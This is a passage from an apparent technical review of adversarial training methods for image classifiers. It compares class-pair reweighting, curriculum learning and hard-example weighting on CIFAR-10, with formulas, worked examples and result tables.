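| FAIR-TAT | 45.0% | 18.7% |
| Standard, CFA averaging | 47.4% | 19.3% |
| FAIR-TAT, CFA averaging | 47.0% | 24.8% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 18.7% |
| TRADES with FAIR-TAT | 48.6% | 20.8% |
| TRADES, CFA averaging | 50.3% | 21.3% |
| TRADES with FAIR-TAT, CFA averaging | 49.8% | 24.0% |

In all four comparisons, FAIR-TAT raises accuracy on the worst class by two to six points and lowers average accuracy by about one point or less. It also raises clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.5% with standard training, but barely changes it with TRADES.

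The false positive score itself seems to contribute little. Medi and colleagues also tried choosing targets uniformly at random. When all classes had the same perturbation limit, worst-class accuracy under PGD was 19.0% with random targets and 17.7% with score-based targets. With separate limits, the figures were 18.4% and 19.7%. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so the gain in fairness comes mainly from targeting a wider range of classes. Levi and Kontorovich's random targets similarly raised average clean accuracy and lowered average robust accuracy.

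Random targets shift training from hard class pairs to easy ones, which is nearly the opposite of SPAT's approach. The weakest class gains slightly from the shift.

### Trading robustness between similar classes

FRL adjusts a class according to its own errors, without accounting for the effect on other classes. But if a model enlarges the region it classifies as cat, most of the added region comes from dogs and very little from trucks. DAFA, which Hyungyu Lee and colleagues published in 2024, uses this dependence between classes. According to Medi and colleagues, DAFA sets each class's loss weight and perturbation limit by how similar the classes are, in order to shift robustness between similar classes.

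DAFA thus uses pairs to decide on the weights but applies the weights to whole classes.

### Weighting individual confusions

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, point out a weakness in weights based on class accuracy. The class with the lowest accuracy on attacked training images may not have the lowest accuracy on attacked test images. In their measurements, the training and test rankings of classes agreed less after FRL and a related method, FAAL, than after standard adversarial training.

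Their alternative uses the whole confusion matrix. They put the true classes in columns, divide each column by the number of images in that class, and set the diagonal to zero. The sum of a column is then the error rate of that class, and the largest column sum is the worst-class error. They prove an upper bound on this error for a simple type of network:

worst-class error on new images ≤ ν · ‖C‖₂ + a term for the model and the training set

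C is the confusion matrix on attacked training images. Its spectral norm, ‖C‖₂, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The constant ν is at most the square root of the number of classes, which is about 3.16 for ten classes.

In a million random ten-class matrices, ν averaged 1.06 and never exceeded 1.16, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that the bound is tight. However, random matrices have fairly even errors, unlike the confusion matrices of real models. If a model misclassified only cats and spread those errors evenly over the other nine classes, ν would have to be 3.

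The effect on training is easier to see from the derivative of the spectral norm:

∂‖C‖₂ / ∂C_ij = u_i · v_j

Here u and v are the matrix's leading singular vectors. Roughly, u_i is large if the model mislabels many images as class i, and v_j is large if it mislabels many images of class j. Suppose a model labels 40% of attacked dogs as cats, 2% of attacked dogs as trucks, and 5% of attacked cats as trucks, with the same rates in reverse. The derivative is then about 0.49 for the two dog–cat cells and 0.08 or 0.09 for each cell that involves truck.

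Counts can't be differentiated, so Jin and colleagues replace each one with a divergence between the label and the prediction, summed over the images in that cell. As printed, their formula is infinite for any prediction that isn't completely certain, but swapping its two arguments gives the ordinary cross-entropy. On that reading, the regularizer adds a cross-entropy term for misclassified attacked images, with each image weighted by its cell. This method, designed for fairness between classes, therefore gives hard pairs more weight, as SPAT does, but on attacked images.

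Jin and colleagues used the regularizer to fine-tune trained models for two passes through the data. The table gives AutoAttack results for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. AWP also perturbs the model's weights during training. Each FRL row shows the version with the higher worst-class accuracy.

| Model | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 52.51% | 23.2% |
| TRADES, then FRL | 49.97% | 35.4% |
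| TRADES, then FAAL | 52.45% | 35.4% |
| TRADES, then spectral regularization | 53.46% | 36.3% |
| TRADES with AWP | 56.18% | 25.8% |
| TRADES with AWP, then FRL | 46.53% | 28.6% |
| TRADES with AWP, then FAAL | 53.93% | 37.0% |
| TRADES with AWP, then spectral regularization | 54.65% | 37.0% |

Spectral regularization raises the TRADES model's worst-class accuracy by 13 points and its average accuracy by about one. When Jin and colleagues used the method to train a PreActResNet-18 from scratch, worst-class accuracy reached 34.9%, compared with 20.7% for TRADES, and average accuracy was again slightly higher. But FAAL, which reweights whole classes, comes within about a point of spectral regularization's worst-class accuracy in both settings, so weighting individual pairs may not be the main reason for the gain. On the stronger AWP model, spectral regularization lowers average accuracy by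 1.5 points. The benefit was smaller for a WideResNet-70-16 trained with a million generated images, where worst-class accuracy rose from 35.1% to 38.6% and average accuracy fell from 63.34% to 62.98%.

### Confusions when some classes are rare

Many real datasets are long-tailed, meaning that a few common classes have most of the images and many others have very few. Under attack, images from rare classes then tend to end up in common ones. Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, use a directed graph to decide which of these confusions to correct. Every so often, their method attacks part of the training set and computes a strength for each arrow from a true class i to a wrong class j:

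G_ij ∝ P_ij · √(n_j / n_max) · 1 / d_ij

P_ij is the share of attacked images from class i that the model labels as j. The square root grows with n_j, the number of images in class j, relative to n_max, the number in the most common class. d_ij is the distance between the average representations of the two classes under attack. The method keeps only the strongest arrows from each class.

Suppose cat is rare, and the model labels 50% of attacked cats as dogs, 20% as birds and 10% as airplanes. Dog and airplane are the most common classes, and bird has a quarter as many images as either. The distances from cat are 0.5 to dog, 0.8 to bird and 1.25 to airplane. Dog then gets 83% of the total strength, compared with 63% if only error counts were used. Bird gets 10% and airplane 7%.

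The graph enters the loss as a penalty on the attacked image x′:

w_y · Σ_j G_yj · max( 0, m − z_y(x′) + z_j(x′) )

The penalty is zero once the true class's logit exceeds class j's by at least m. The factor w_y gives more weight to classes with low robust accuracy. Because the graph is directed, the method can push examples of cat, the rarer class, away from dog without pushing the more numerous dog examples away from cat equally hard.

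Zhao and colleagues tested the method on long-tailed versions of standard datasets. The table gives results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with DAFA for comparison. RoBal and BSL are earlier methods that correct the logits for unequal class sizes.

| Method | Clean, all classes | Robust, all classes | Robust, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.33% | 26.28% | 13.19% |
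| Standard, with DAFA | 64.14% | 30.51% | 21.26% |
| BSL | 70.04% | 31.98% | 22.75% |
| RoBal | 72.43% | 33.47% | 26.71% |
| Standard, with Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing | 71.80% | 35.31% | 27.93% |

The method improves on standard training by nearly 15 points for rare classes, but only part of that gain can come from the graph. The complete method also corrects the logits for class size and changes the weight and perturbation limit of each class. BSL gains 9.6 points from a logit correction of the same form. On harder datasets, the method's lead almost disappears. For rare classes on CIFAR-100, it reached 18.19%, compared with 18.10% for RoBal. On Tiny ImageNet, BSL was slightly ahead over all classes, 13.08% to 13.03%.

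### What the methods change

| Method | What it changes | Level of the change | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAT | Factor on each logit | Pair, on clean images | Average robust accuracy |
| FRL | Loss weight, perturbation limit | True class | Worst class |
| BAT | Stopping point of the attack, label | Image, all wrong classes alike | Worst class |
| FAIR-TAT | Attack target, perturbation limit | Target class and true class | Worst class |
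| DAFA | Loss weight, perturbation limit | True class, based on similar classes | Worst class |
| Spectral regularization | Loss weight | Pair, on attacked images | Worst class |
| Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing | Loss weight, perturbation limit, logit margin | True class and directed pair | Rare classes |

A method can improve accuracy on the worst class while lowering the average. In Medi and colleagues' tests, FRL reached 23.2% on the worst class, compared with 15.4% for standard training, but its average was 1.7 points lower. Someone who compared only averages would reject it. Conversely, SPAT's average accuracy under AutoAttack could hide a loss on cats.

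Worst-class scores are also less certain than averages. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a score of 20% has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. Jin and colleagues report that their regularizer raised the worst-class score on Tiny ImageNet from 0% to 2% or 4%. Each class there has 50 test images, so the gain is one or two images.

The point in training at which researchers test a model can matter even more. For CFA with TRADES on a PreActResNet-18, Medi and colleagues report 21.3% accuracy on the worst class under AutoAttack, while Jin and colleagues report 26.5%. The averages across classes are almost equal, at 50.3% and 50.1%. Medi and colleagues tested the weights from the end of training, while Jin and colleagues report the best results during training, which probably explains much of the difference. This five-point gap is as large as most of the improvements reported for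 these methods.

### Features that similar classes share

Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, link this to the loss of features that several classes share. Their explanation gives a reason not to separate similar classes as far as possible.

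Cars and trucks share features such as wheels, which help distinguish a car from a frog but not from a truck. Wei and colleagues propose that a model first learns shared and class-specific features together. Later, the shared features make the training loss harder to lower, because wheels on a car also raise the truck logit. The model then relies more on features that only one class has, such as a car's curved roof, and becomes easier to attack on new images.

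To measure sharing, they split the logit of the true class into the contributions of the individual features. If h_k is the value of feature k and w_ik its weight for class i, the contribution is h_k · w_ik. Averaging these contributions over attacked test images of class i gives a list A_i. The similarity of two classes is the cosine between their lists:

C_ij = A_i · A_j / ( ‖A_i‖ ‖A_j‖ )

The class attribution similarity (CAS) is the sum of all positive C_ij between different classes.

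Suppose wheels contribute 3 to the car logit on car images, and the curved roof contributes 2. On truck images, wheels contribute 3 to the truck logit, and the cargo bed contributes 2. Listed in the order wheels, roof, cargo bed, the contributions are (3, 2, 0) for cars and (3, 0, 2) for trucks, with a cosine similarity of 0.69. If wheels contributed only 1 and the roof and cargo bed each contributed 3 to their own class, the similarity would fall to 0.10.

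Wei and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. CAS rose until the model reached its best robust accuracy, at pass 108, and had fallen clearly by the end. They found the same drop between the best point and the end across several datasets, architectures and types of perturbation limit. Heat maps of the image regions behind a decision fit the explanation. In one image of a car, the best version of the model used the whole vehicle, including the wheels, while the final version used only the roof. But the images were chosen because the best version classified them correctly and the final version did not, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

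Wei and colleagues also analyze a synthetic model in which shared and class-specific features are separate. In that model, shared features help robust classification, but the training loss under attack is more sensitive to them. A larger perturbation limit makes training more likely to eliminate the shared features. This agrees with the observation that robust overfitting is mild at a limit of 2/255 and more severe at 8/255.

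The evidence still doesn't establish that losing shared features causes robust overfitting, because both could result from the model memorizing its training images. Neural collapse is another possible explanation. Su and colleagues also found it after long adversarial training, and it would probably lower CAS whether or not shared features mattered.

### Why soft labels could preserve shared features

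The gradient identity shows how the value of a shared feature changes during training. If a feature raises the car and truck logits equally, the loss on a car image falls at a rate equal to the combined probability of the other eight classes. If it raises only the car logit, the rate is the combined probability of all nine wrong classes. The table uses invented probabilities for an attacked car image.

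| Stage | Car | Truck | Other classes | Gain from a shared feature | Gain from a car-only feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Late | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Early on, the shared feature lowers the loss on the car image almost half as much as the car-only feature does. Later it lowers the loss a tenth as much. On this calculation, a shared feature raises the loss only if it raises the truck logit more than the car logit, so an equally shared feature never does.

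An ordinary label for a car image gives truck a probability of zero, so training keeps pushing the two classes apart however small the predicted probability of truck becomes. A soft label might give 84% to car, 15% to truck and 1% to the rest. Once the prediction matches that label, the gradient with respect to the logits is zero, so the image no longer pushes the model to replace wheel features with roof features.

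Soft labels often come from distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions of a trained teacher model. Wei and colleagues cite an improvement in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this kind of training, from 41% to 48%. In their own distillation experiment, CAS was nearly the same at the best point in training and at the end, as their explanation predicts.

A soft label should have this effect only if it gives the extra probability to the wrong class that shares the features. BAT's uniform target gives truck and frog the same probability on a car image. Bilateral adversarial training gives the most confusable class almost no probability, so it pushes similar classes apart even more strongly than an ordinary label does.

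### Whether separating hard pairs removes shared features

The same calculation applies to pair weights. For cross-entropy, a shared feature's value relative to a car-only feature is one minus truck's share of the wrong-class weight. In the early row of the table, truck's share is 55%, so the relative value is 45%. Doubling the weight on the car–truck pair raises the share to 71% and lowers the relative value to 29%. With the margin loss, the relative value is zero from the start because only the leading pair counts.

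MART can go further, because its boosted cross-entropy gives the other wrong classes negative weights once an attack has moved a dog image past 50% cat. A feature shared equally by dog and cat then raises the loss slightly, so training on that image would weaken the feature. Giving hard pairs more weight could therefore make the model lose shared features faster, at least when the weights act directly on the cross-entropy gradient.

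SPAT's factors can lower or raise the relative value of a shared feature, depending on the image, because they also soften the probabilities. In the three-class example used to explain the factors, which has a dog photograph, a feature that raises the dog and cat cosines equally drops from 5% relative value to about zero. With seven more easy classes, its relative value rises from 28% to 50%, because the easy classes together keep more probability. SPAT's robustness term could also protect shared features, because the clean prediction may give cat some probability and so act somewhat like a soft label.

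These calculations concern single images and can't predict what a whole network learns. A direct test would be to train the same network with and without pair weights, measuring CAS and AutoAttack accuracy throughout. If the weights speed up the loss of shared features, adding them should make CAS start to fall earlier and robust accuracy peak earlier. The two passes of fine-tuning in Jin and colleagues' experiments would probably be too few to show this, because Wei and colleagues' model took more than 100 passes to reach its peak.

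## How pair reweighting compares with curriculum and self-paced learning

SPAT shares part of its name with self-paced learning, an older method that trains a model on easy examples before hard ones, but SPAT gives more weight to hard class pairs from the first batch. Researchers disagree about whether hard examples help or harm adversarial training, and most of their evidence concerns images rather than class pairs.

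### Easy examples first

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed curriculum learning in 2009. A teacher outside the model ranks the training examples by difficulty, and the model trains on the easy ones before the rest. In one experiment, a network learned to classify regular shapes, such as circles and squares, before more varied ones, such as ellipses and rectangles.

In self-paced learning, which M. Pawan Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2010, the model's own loss replaces the teacher. Each example i has a loss L_i and a switch v_i, which is 1 if the model trains on the example and 0 if it doesn't. Training minimizes

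Σ_i v_i L_i − λ Σ_i v_i

over both the switches and the model's weights. Each example adds v_i (L_i − λ) to the total, so it pays to include an example only if its loss is below λ. Without the second sum, the best choice would be to include nothing. The algorithm sets the switches, trains on the included examples, and then raises λ to let in harder ones.

Suppose a model has three photographs labeled "dog":

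| Photograph | Probability of dog | Loss | Included at λ = 0.5 | Included at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 90% | 0.11 | Yes | Yes |
| Half hidden | 55% | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| Actually a cat | 15% | 1.90 | No | No |

At λ = 0.5, including the half-hidden dog would raise the total by 0.10. At λ = 1, it lowers the total by 0.40. The method excludes the mislabeled cat until λ reaches 1.9, after the model has learned from the other two examples. This delay is part of the method's appeal, because wrong labels tend to produce high losses.

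Hou and colleagues use "self-paced" to mean that SPAT's factors change as the model's angles change. They cite neither Bengio's paper nor Kumar's, and SPAT has no switches or λ. If training lowers the cosine between a dog photograph and the cat prototype from 0.5 to 0.2, cat's factor drops from 0.7 to 0.4. The factor is therefore largest while the pair is hard and shrinks as the model learns to separate the two classes. Self-paced learning would start a hard example's weight at zero and raise it to one.

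### Hard examples first

Hou and colleagues place their method closer to hard-example mining, which concentrates training on the examples the model gets wrong. Online hard example mining, which Abhinav Shrivastava and colleagues proposed in 2016 for detecting objects in pictures, computes the loss of every candidate region and updates the model on those with the highest losses. Most candidate regions contain only easily classified background, which would otherwise take up most of the training.

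The focal loss, from a 2017 paper by Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues, makes the same shift gradually:

FL = −(1 − p_y)^γ · log p_y

With γ = 2, the focal loss multiplies the three photographs' losses by 0.01, 0.20 and 0.72. The ratio of the mislabeled cat's loss to the clear view's rises from 18 to about 1,300. The focal loss gives the most weight to the photograph that self-paced learning keeps out longest, which is useful if the photograph shows an unusual dog and harmful if the label is wrong.

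### An image with an easy pair and a hard pair

All the methods above weight whole images, which leaves each wrong class's share of the update unchanged. This includes the focal loss, since it depends only on the probability of the true class. But a dog image in CIFAR-10 belongs to nine class pairs, which can differ greatly in difficulty.

A self-paced method for pairs would need a loss for each pair. A natural choice is log(1 + exp(z_j − z_y)), where z_y is the logit of the true class and z_j is the logit of another class j. This is the cross-entropy the model would have if only those two classes existed. Suppose an attacked dog photograph has logits of 3 for dog, 3 for cat, 0 for horse and −2 for truck.

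| Unit | Loss | Included at λ = 0.5 | Included at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.72 | No | Yes |
| Dog–cat | 0.69 | No | Yes |
| Dog–horse | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Dog–truck | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |

At λ = 0.5, ordinary self-paced learning would drop this photograph. The pair version would keep its two easy pairs, but the model could learn little from them, because horse and truck together account for only about 5% of the wrong-class weight under cross-entropy. An easy-first rule for pairs discards most of the training signal, while an easy-first rule for images need not.

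The rule also fails at the start of training. An untrained network gives all classes roughly the same logit, so every pair has a loss near 0.69 and the losses provide no basis for ranking the pairs. A curriculum for pairs would therefore need a teacher to set the order, perhaps starting with animals against vehicles and adding dog against cat later.

A mislabeled image is a problem for SPAT as well. If a cat image labeled "dog" has a cosine of 0.1 with dog and 0.7 with cat, the factors are 1.1 and 0.9, among the highest the method assigns. Training then pushes the image away from its correct class.

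### Weak attacks first

In adversarial training, developers can also make an example easier by using a weaker attack. Curriculum Adversarial Training, which Qi-Zhi Cai and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures an attack's strength by its number of PGD steps. It starts with weak attacks and adds steps as the model learns to resist them. Each batch mixes images attacked at several strengths so that the model stays resistant to the weaker attacks.

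Yisen Wang, who later proposed MART, and colleagues argued in 2019 that the number of steps is a poor measure, since the same number can bring one image close to the worst case and leave another far from it. They measured how far an attack is from convergence with

c(x′) = ε · ‖∇L(x′)‖₁ − (x′ − x) · ∇L(x′)

The first term is the largest increase in loss that any allowed change could produce if the loss were linear with this gradient. The second is the increase from the current change under the same assumption. Suppose two pixels may each move by at most 1 and have gradients of 3 and −1. The change (1, −0.5) gives c = 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so the attack could still improve, while (1, −1) gives c = 0. The training attack stops once c falls below a threshold, which starts high and declines to zero during training. Wang and colleagues found that well-converged attacks are important late in training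 but unnecessary early on, when they can even lower final robustness.

Friendly Adversarial Training, from 2020, chooses a mild attack for each image separately. As *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) describes it, the method looks for the image x′ with the lowest loss that the model still misclassifies by a margin ρ:

min L(x′, y), subject to L(x′, y) − min_k L(x′, k) ≥ ρ

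PGD stops as soon as the predicted label changes, or a few steps later. A more robust model takes more steps to fool, so the attacks grow stronger as training goes on, without a preset schedule.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) lists the scores that the original papers reported for a large network on CIFAR-10. Friendly training had higher clean accuracy than standard adversarial training, at 88.18% compared with 86.62%. Their PGD-20 scores were almost the same, at 46.79% and 46.73%. Under a stronger PGD attack with 40 steps and five restarts, friendly training scored slightly lower, at 45.80% compared with 46.08%.

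Gradually strengthening the attacks during training also slightly changes how much weight each class pair gets. Each attack step toward cat raises cat's share of the wrong-class weight, so stronger attacks shift training further toward the hard pair, even without explicit pair weights.

### More weight on images that are easy to attack

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) is based on the observation that even large networks lack the capacity to fit attacked images. Networks that easily fit every clean CIFAR-10 image hardly reached zero error on attacked ones within 100 passes through the data. The paper concludes that a model should use its limited capacity on images near a decision boundary.

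GAIRAT estimates the distance to the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps that the model withstands before it misclassifies the image. With at most K steps, the weight is

w = ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K) ) ) / 2

The λ in this formula has nothing to do with the threshold in self-paced learning. It shifts the whole curve, and a very large value would give all images equal weight. For K = 10 and λ = 0, the weights are:

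| Steps withstood | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.00005 |

GAIRAT rescales the weights so they average one, then multiplies each attacked image's cross-entropy by its weight. Training may begin with equal weights, because the distances mean little while the classifier is still poor.

An image that the model misclassifies without any attack has κ = 0 and gets the full weight. The paper notes that such an image could be an outlier, far on the wrong side of the boundary, and might be discarded. However, it does not treat outliers separately and gives all misclassified images a large weight. The mislabeled cat would therefore count about 22,000 times as much as a dog that withstands all ten attack steps.

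MAIL, proposed by Feng Liu and colleagues in 2021, replaces the step count, which can take only a few values, with a continuous margin:

m = p_y − max_(j≠y) p_j

w = 1 / ( 1 + exp( γ (m − β) ) )

The probabilities usually come from the attacked image, and γ sets the steepness of the curve and β its position. Suppose γ = 10 and β = 0, and two attacked images each have 45% for dog, the correct class. In the first, cat also has 45%, so the margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5. In the second, no wrong class has more than 20%, so the margin is at least 0.25 and the weight is at most 0.08. The focal loss would give both images the same weight. MAIL uses an image's hardest pair to set its weight, but applies that weight to all of the image's pairs.

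Lin, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness*, discard easy images altogether. Their method, HAM, runs three PGD steps on each image and drops it for the current pass if the model still labels it correctly. About 54% of the training images met this condition. The remaining images go through the rest of the attack and get the weight

w = sigmoid( largest change in the logits in one attack step + λ )

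where the change is the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. With λ = 0, every weight lies between 0.5 and 1, so the decision to drop an image matters more than the exact weight. Dropping images early also cut the time for one pass through the data from 142 to 78 seconds.

HAM does have a schedule, starting only after the 50th of 120 training epochs, because training fluctuated and converged poorly when Lin and colleagues used it from the start. For a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, HAM raised average robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.38% to 51.95% and worst-class accuracy from 14.5% to 35.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.62% to 82.94%.

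### Why GAIRAT did so badly under AutoAttack

Hou and colleagues' comparison on a ResNet-18 includes both GAIRAT and MAIL:

| Method | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.70% | 45.73% | 48.62% | 46.90% |
| GAIRAT | 54.85% | 52.68% | 40.73% | 35.90% |
| MAIL | 55.06% | 53.26% | 48.67% | 44.32% |

Both methods beat standard training by about eight points under PGD-20 but do worse than it under AutoAttack. The WideResNet-34-10 scores that Hou and colleagues took from the MAIL paper show the same reversal. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT scores 40.30%, MAIL 47.10% and standard training 48.46%.

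Adding 80 PGD steps lowers GAIRAT's score by about two points, whereas switching to the margin loss lowers it by fourteen, so the problem must be the direction of the cross-entropy attack. Before Hou and colleagues published their table, Hitaj and colleagues found evidence of this. They trained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 and multiplied its logits by 10 before the softmax during the attack. The first column of scores below comes from the methods' original papers and the second from Hitaj and colleagues' tests.

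| Method | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly Adversarial Training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

They tried multiplying the logits by factors from 0.01 to 100. The attack on GAIRAT was strongest at a factor of 10, while the attacks on the other two models were strongest with the logits unchanged. They conclude that the weights cause a subtle form of gradient masking, and that multiplying the logits by 10 restores the gradient.

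The gradient identity suggests a more specific explanation, because multiplying the logits also shifts the attack's weight to the runner-up class. Suppose a dog image has logits of 1.0 for dog, 0.6 for cat and 0.2 for each of eight other classes. Cat gets 16% of the attack's weight, and the eight other classes share 84%. After the logits are multiplied by 10, cat gets 87%. If GAIRAT's predictions are as flat as the original logits in this example, ordinary PGD pushes the image in many directions at once, as it does with hypersphere embedding.

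They would plausibly be flat because once an image withstands all ten steps, its weight is almost zero, and nothing in the loss rewards the model for becoming more confident about it.

A misleading test can't by itself make a model less robust, so it doesn't explain why GAIRAT ends up 11 points below standard training. The cause may be GAIRAT's step count, which comes from the same cross-entropy attack. If that attack fails on an image because it finds no good direction, GAIRAT treats the image as safe and stops training on it, even though an attack aimed at the cat class would succeed. Counting the steps of a margin-loss attack instead would test this explanation.

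Hitaj and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack on the model trained only on CIFAR-10, though they expected that model to be vulnerable. Their scaling attack therefore only partly explains the 35.90%. HAM could have the same weakness, because it also uses a short cross-entropy attack to assess images, and Lin and colleagues' main comparison relies on PGD-20.

### Harm from the hardest examples

The case against hard examples comes mainly from *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Its first author, Hyungyu Lee, also led the work on DAFA. The journal received the paper in December 2022 and published it in February 2025.

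Lee and colleagues call an image hard if the model often misclassified it during training. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with and without 10,000 of the 50,000 training images and measured robust accuracy with A³, an efficient attack that adapts its random starting points.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
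| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the data made the model more robust but less accurate on clean images. Lee and colleagues attribute this to memorization, where the model learns the label of a particular image without learning anything that applies to new images.

The timing is consistent with this explanation. When the learning rate drops at pass 100, robust accuracy starts to rise on the hard training images and fall on the test images. Accuracy on the easy training images hardly changes.

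They also trained models on only 10,000 hard images. With ordinary training, clean accuracy was 77.60%, almost as high as the 78.46% from 10,000 easy images. With adversarial training, robust accuracy was 8.68%, worse than guessing, compared with 39.56% for the easy images. So the hard images contain usable information, but very little of it remains useful under attack.

In another test, a model's robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images was close to 0% when it trained without them and up to 100% when it trained with them. The low figure is less informative than it looks, because Lee and colleagues had selected images that were often misclassified. A better test was to replace the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones. Robust accuracy on the test set stayed about the same, so the correct labels had contributed almost nothing to it. Robust accuracy fell when the 5,000 easiest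 images were given random labels instead.

A simple two-class model illustrates why attacks make the problem worse. The size of an image's update is proportional to one minus the probability the classifier gives the true class. If a hard image starts 1 unit from the boundary and an easy one 4 units, and an attack moves both 2 units toward the wrong class, that factor rises from 0.27 to 0.73 for the hard image but only from 0.02 to 0.12 for the easy one. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this for a linear classifier.

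Rather than remove hard images, they soften the labels in proportion to difficulty. If S_i is the difficulty of image i on a scale from 0 to 1, the true class gets

1 − (1 − λ) S_i

of the label and the wrong classes share the rest equally. The easiest image keeps an ordinary label, and the hardest has λ for its true class. The table compares this method, DPLS, with removing the hardest tenth of the images and with giving every image the same amount of smoothing. All three changes begin after pass 90.

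| Change to standard adversarial training | Clean accuracy | PGD | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 56.44% | 51.80% |
| Remove the hardest tenth | 86.44% | 56.18% | 52.56% |
| Equal smoothing | 86.96% | 57.20% | 51.99% |
| DPLS | 87.13% | 58.43% | 54.03% |

DPLS gains about two points under both attacks, so its improvement is less likely to be an artifact of gradient masking. Equal smoothing gains almost nothing under the stronger attack. DPLS also raises MART's A³ score from 52.19% to 53.18%.

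Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) likewise report that using training data adaptively reduces overfitting to attacked images and improves robustness, including in fast adversarial training and when fine-tuning a pretrained model.

### What could reconcile the two sides

Lin and colleagues find that dropping easy images improves robustness, whereas Lee and colleagues find that it reduces robustness and that dropping hard images improves it. The results conflict partly because the two papers use "hard" differently. HAM keeps the 46% of images whose predicted class a three-step attack can change. Lee and colleagues remove only the hardest 10% or 20%, and find that the benefit shrinks when they remove more. A model could do best when trained on the images in between, which are vulnerable but still learnable.

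The two experiments also drop easy images differently. Lee and colleagues remove a fixed set, while HAM reselects the images to drop in every pass, so an image that becomes vulnerable returns to training. This lowers the risk of ignoring easy images, provided the three-step attack detects the vulnerable ones.

A reverse experiment in the 2025 journal version by Lin and colleagues drops the hard images and keeps the easy ones. The accuracies here are calculated from the error rates in that version.

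| Images used in the later passes | Average, PGD-20 | Worst class, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43.38% | 14.5% |
| Hard only (HAM) | 51.95% | 35.8% |
| Easy only | 47.06% | 16.1% |

Lin and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that hard images are the useful ones. But training on easy images alone also beat training on all images, by 3.7 points on average. The baseline is weak, since a PreActResNet-18 can reach about 47% even under AutoAttack, a harder test. It had probably overfitted by the end of its 120 passes. If so, almost any change that limits overfitting would look like an improvement. Dropping 10% to 40% of images at random gave 15.2% to 16.5% on the worst class, so keeping only the easy images was no better than random removal for that class. HAM's large gain on the worst class is more convincing, but it also needs to be tested with AutoAttack.

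The perturbation limit matters as well. Lee and colleagues removed the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 at three limits:

| Limit | Change in A³ accuracy, standard training | Change, TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | +0.76 | +0.56 |
| 4/255 | +0.68 | −0.18 |
| 2/255 | −0.34 | −0.60 |

Most of these changes are small enough to be partly noise, but they follow the expected order. With a small limit, even a hard image can keep features that an attack can't remove, so the model has something to learn from it.

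How a method uses a hard image may matter more than how much weight it gives the image. *Fairness is essential for robustness* (Mou, Yue and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairAT, which selects the images with the highest cross-entropy before each pass and alters them, for instance by blanking out a patch. The model then trains on a different version each time and has less opportunity to memorize one. Unlike GAIRAT, FairAT gains from hard images under AutoAttack. It raised the average AutoAttack accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 from 47.73% with TRADES to 48.67%, and that of the worst class from 17.3% to 26.7%. On a WideResNet-28-10, the average rose from 50.76% to 52.58% and the worst class from 25.2% to 32.2%.

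*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, from 2023, also emphasizes vulnerable images, by regularizing them more strongly, and reports better clean and robust accuracy. Extra weight on a label-free penalty like the TRADES divergence encourages stable predictions without directly pushing the model to memorize a doubtful label. GAIRAT does push the model to memorize such labels, because it multiplies the cross-entropy on the attacked image.

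By this reasoning, SPAT should be less vulnerable to wrong labels than GAIRAT, because its attack uses only the robustness term, which has no labels. Its pair factors increase the effect of a wrong label on clean images, but Lee and colleagues found that hard images raise clean accuracy. This fits SPAT's ablation, in which the factors helped more on clean images than under PGD-20.

### Pair weights on a schedule

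None of these methods combines an easy-to-hard schedule with weights on class pairs. GAIRAT's period of equal weights and HAM's late start apply to whole images. The closest is the spectral regularization of Jin and colleagues, in the experiments where they added it only after normal training. They used it from the start only on a smaller network, so their results can't show whether the late start helped.

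It would be easy to add a schedule to SPAT. If g is a pair factor and t rises from 0 to 1 during training, one could use

1 + t (g − 1)

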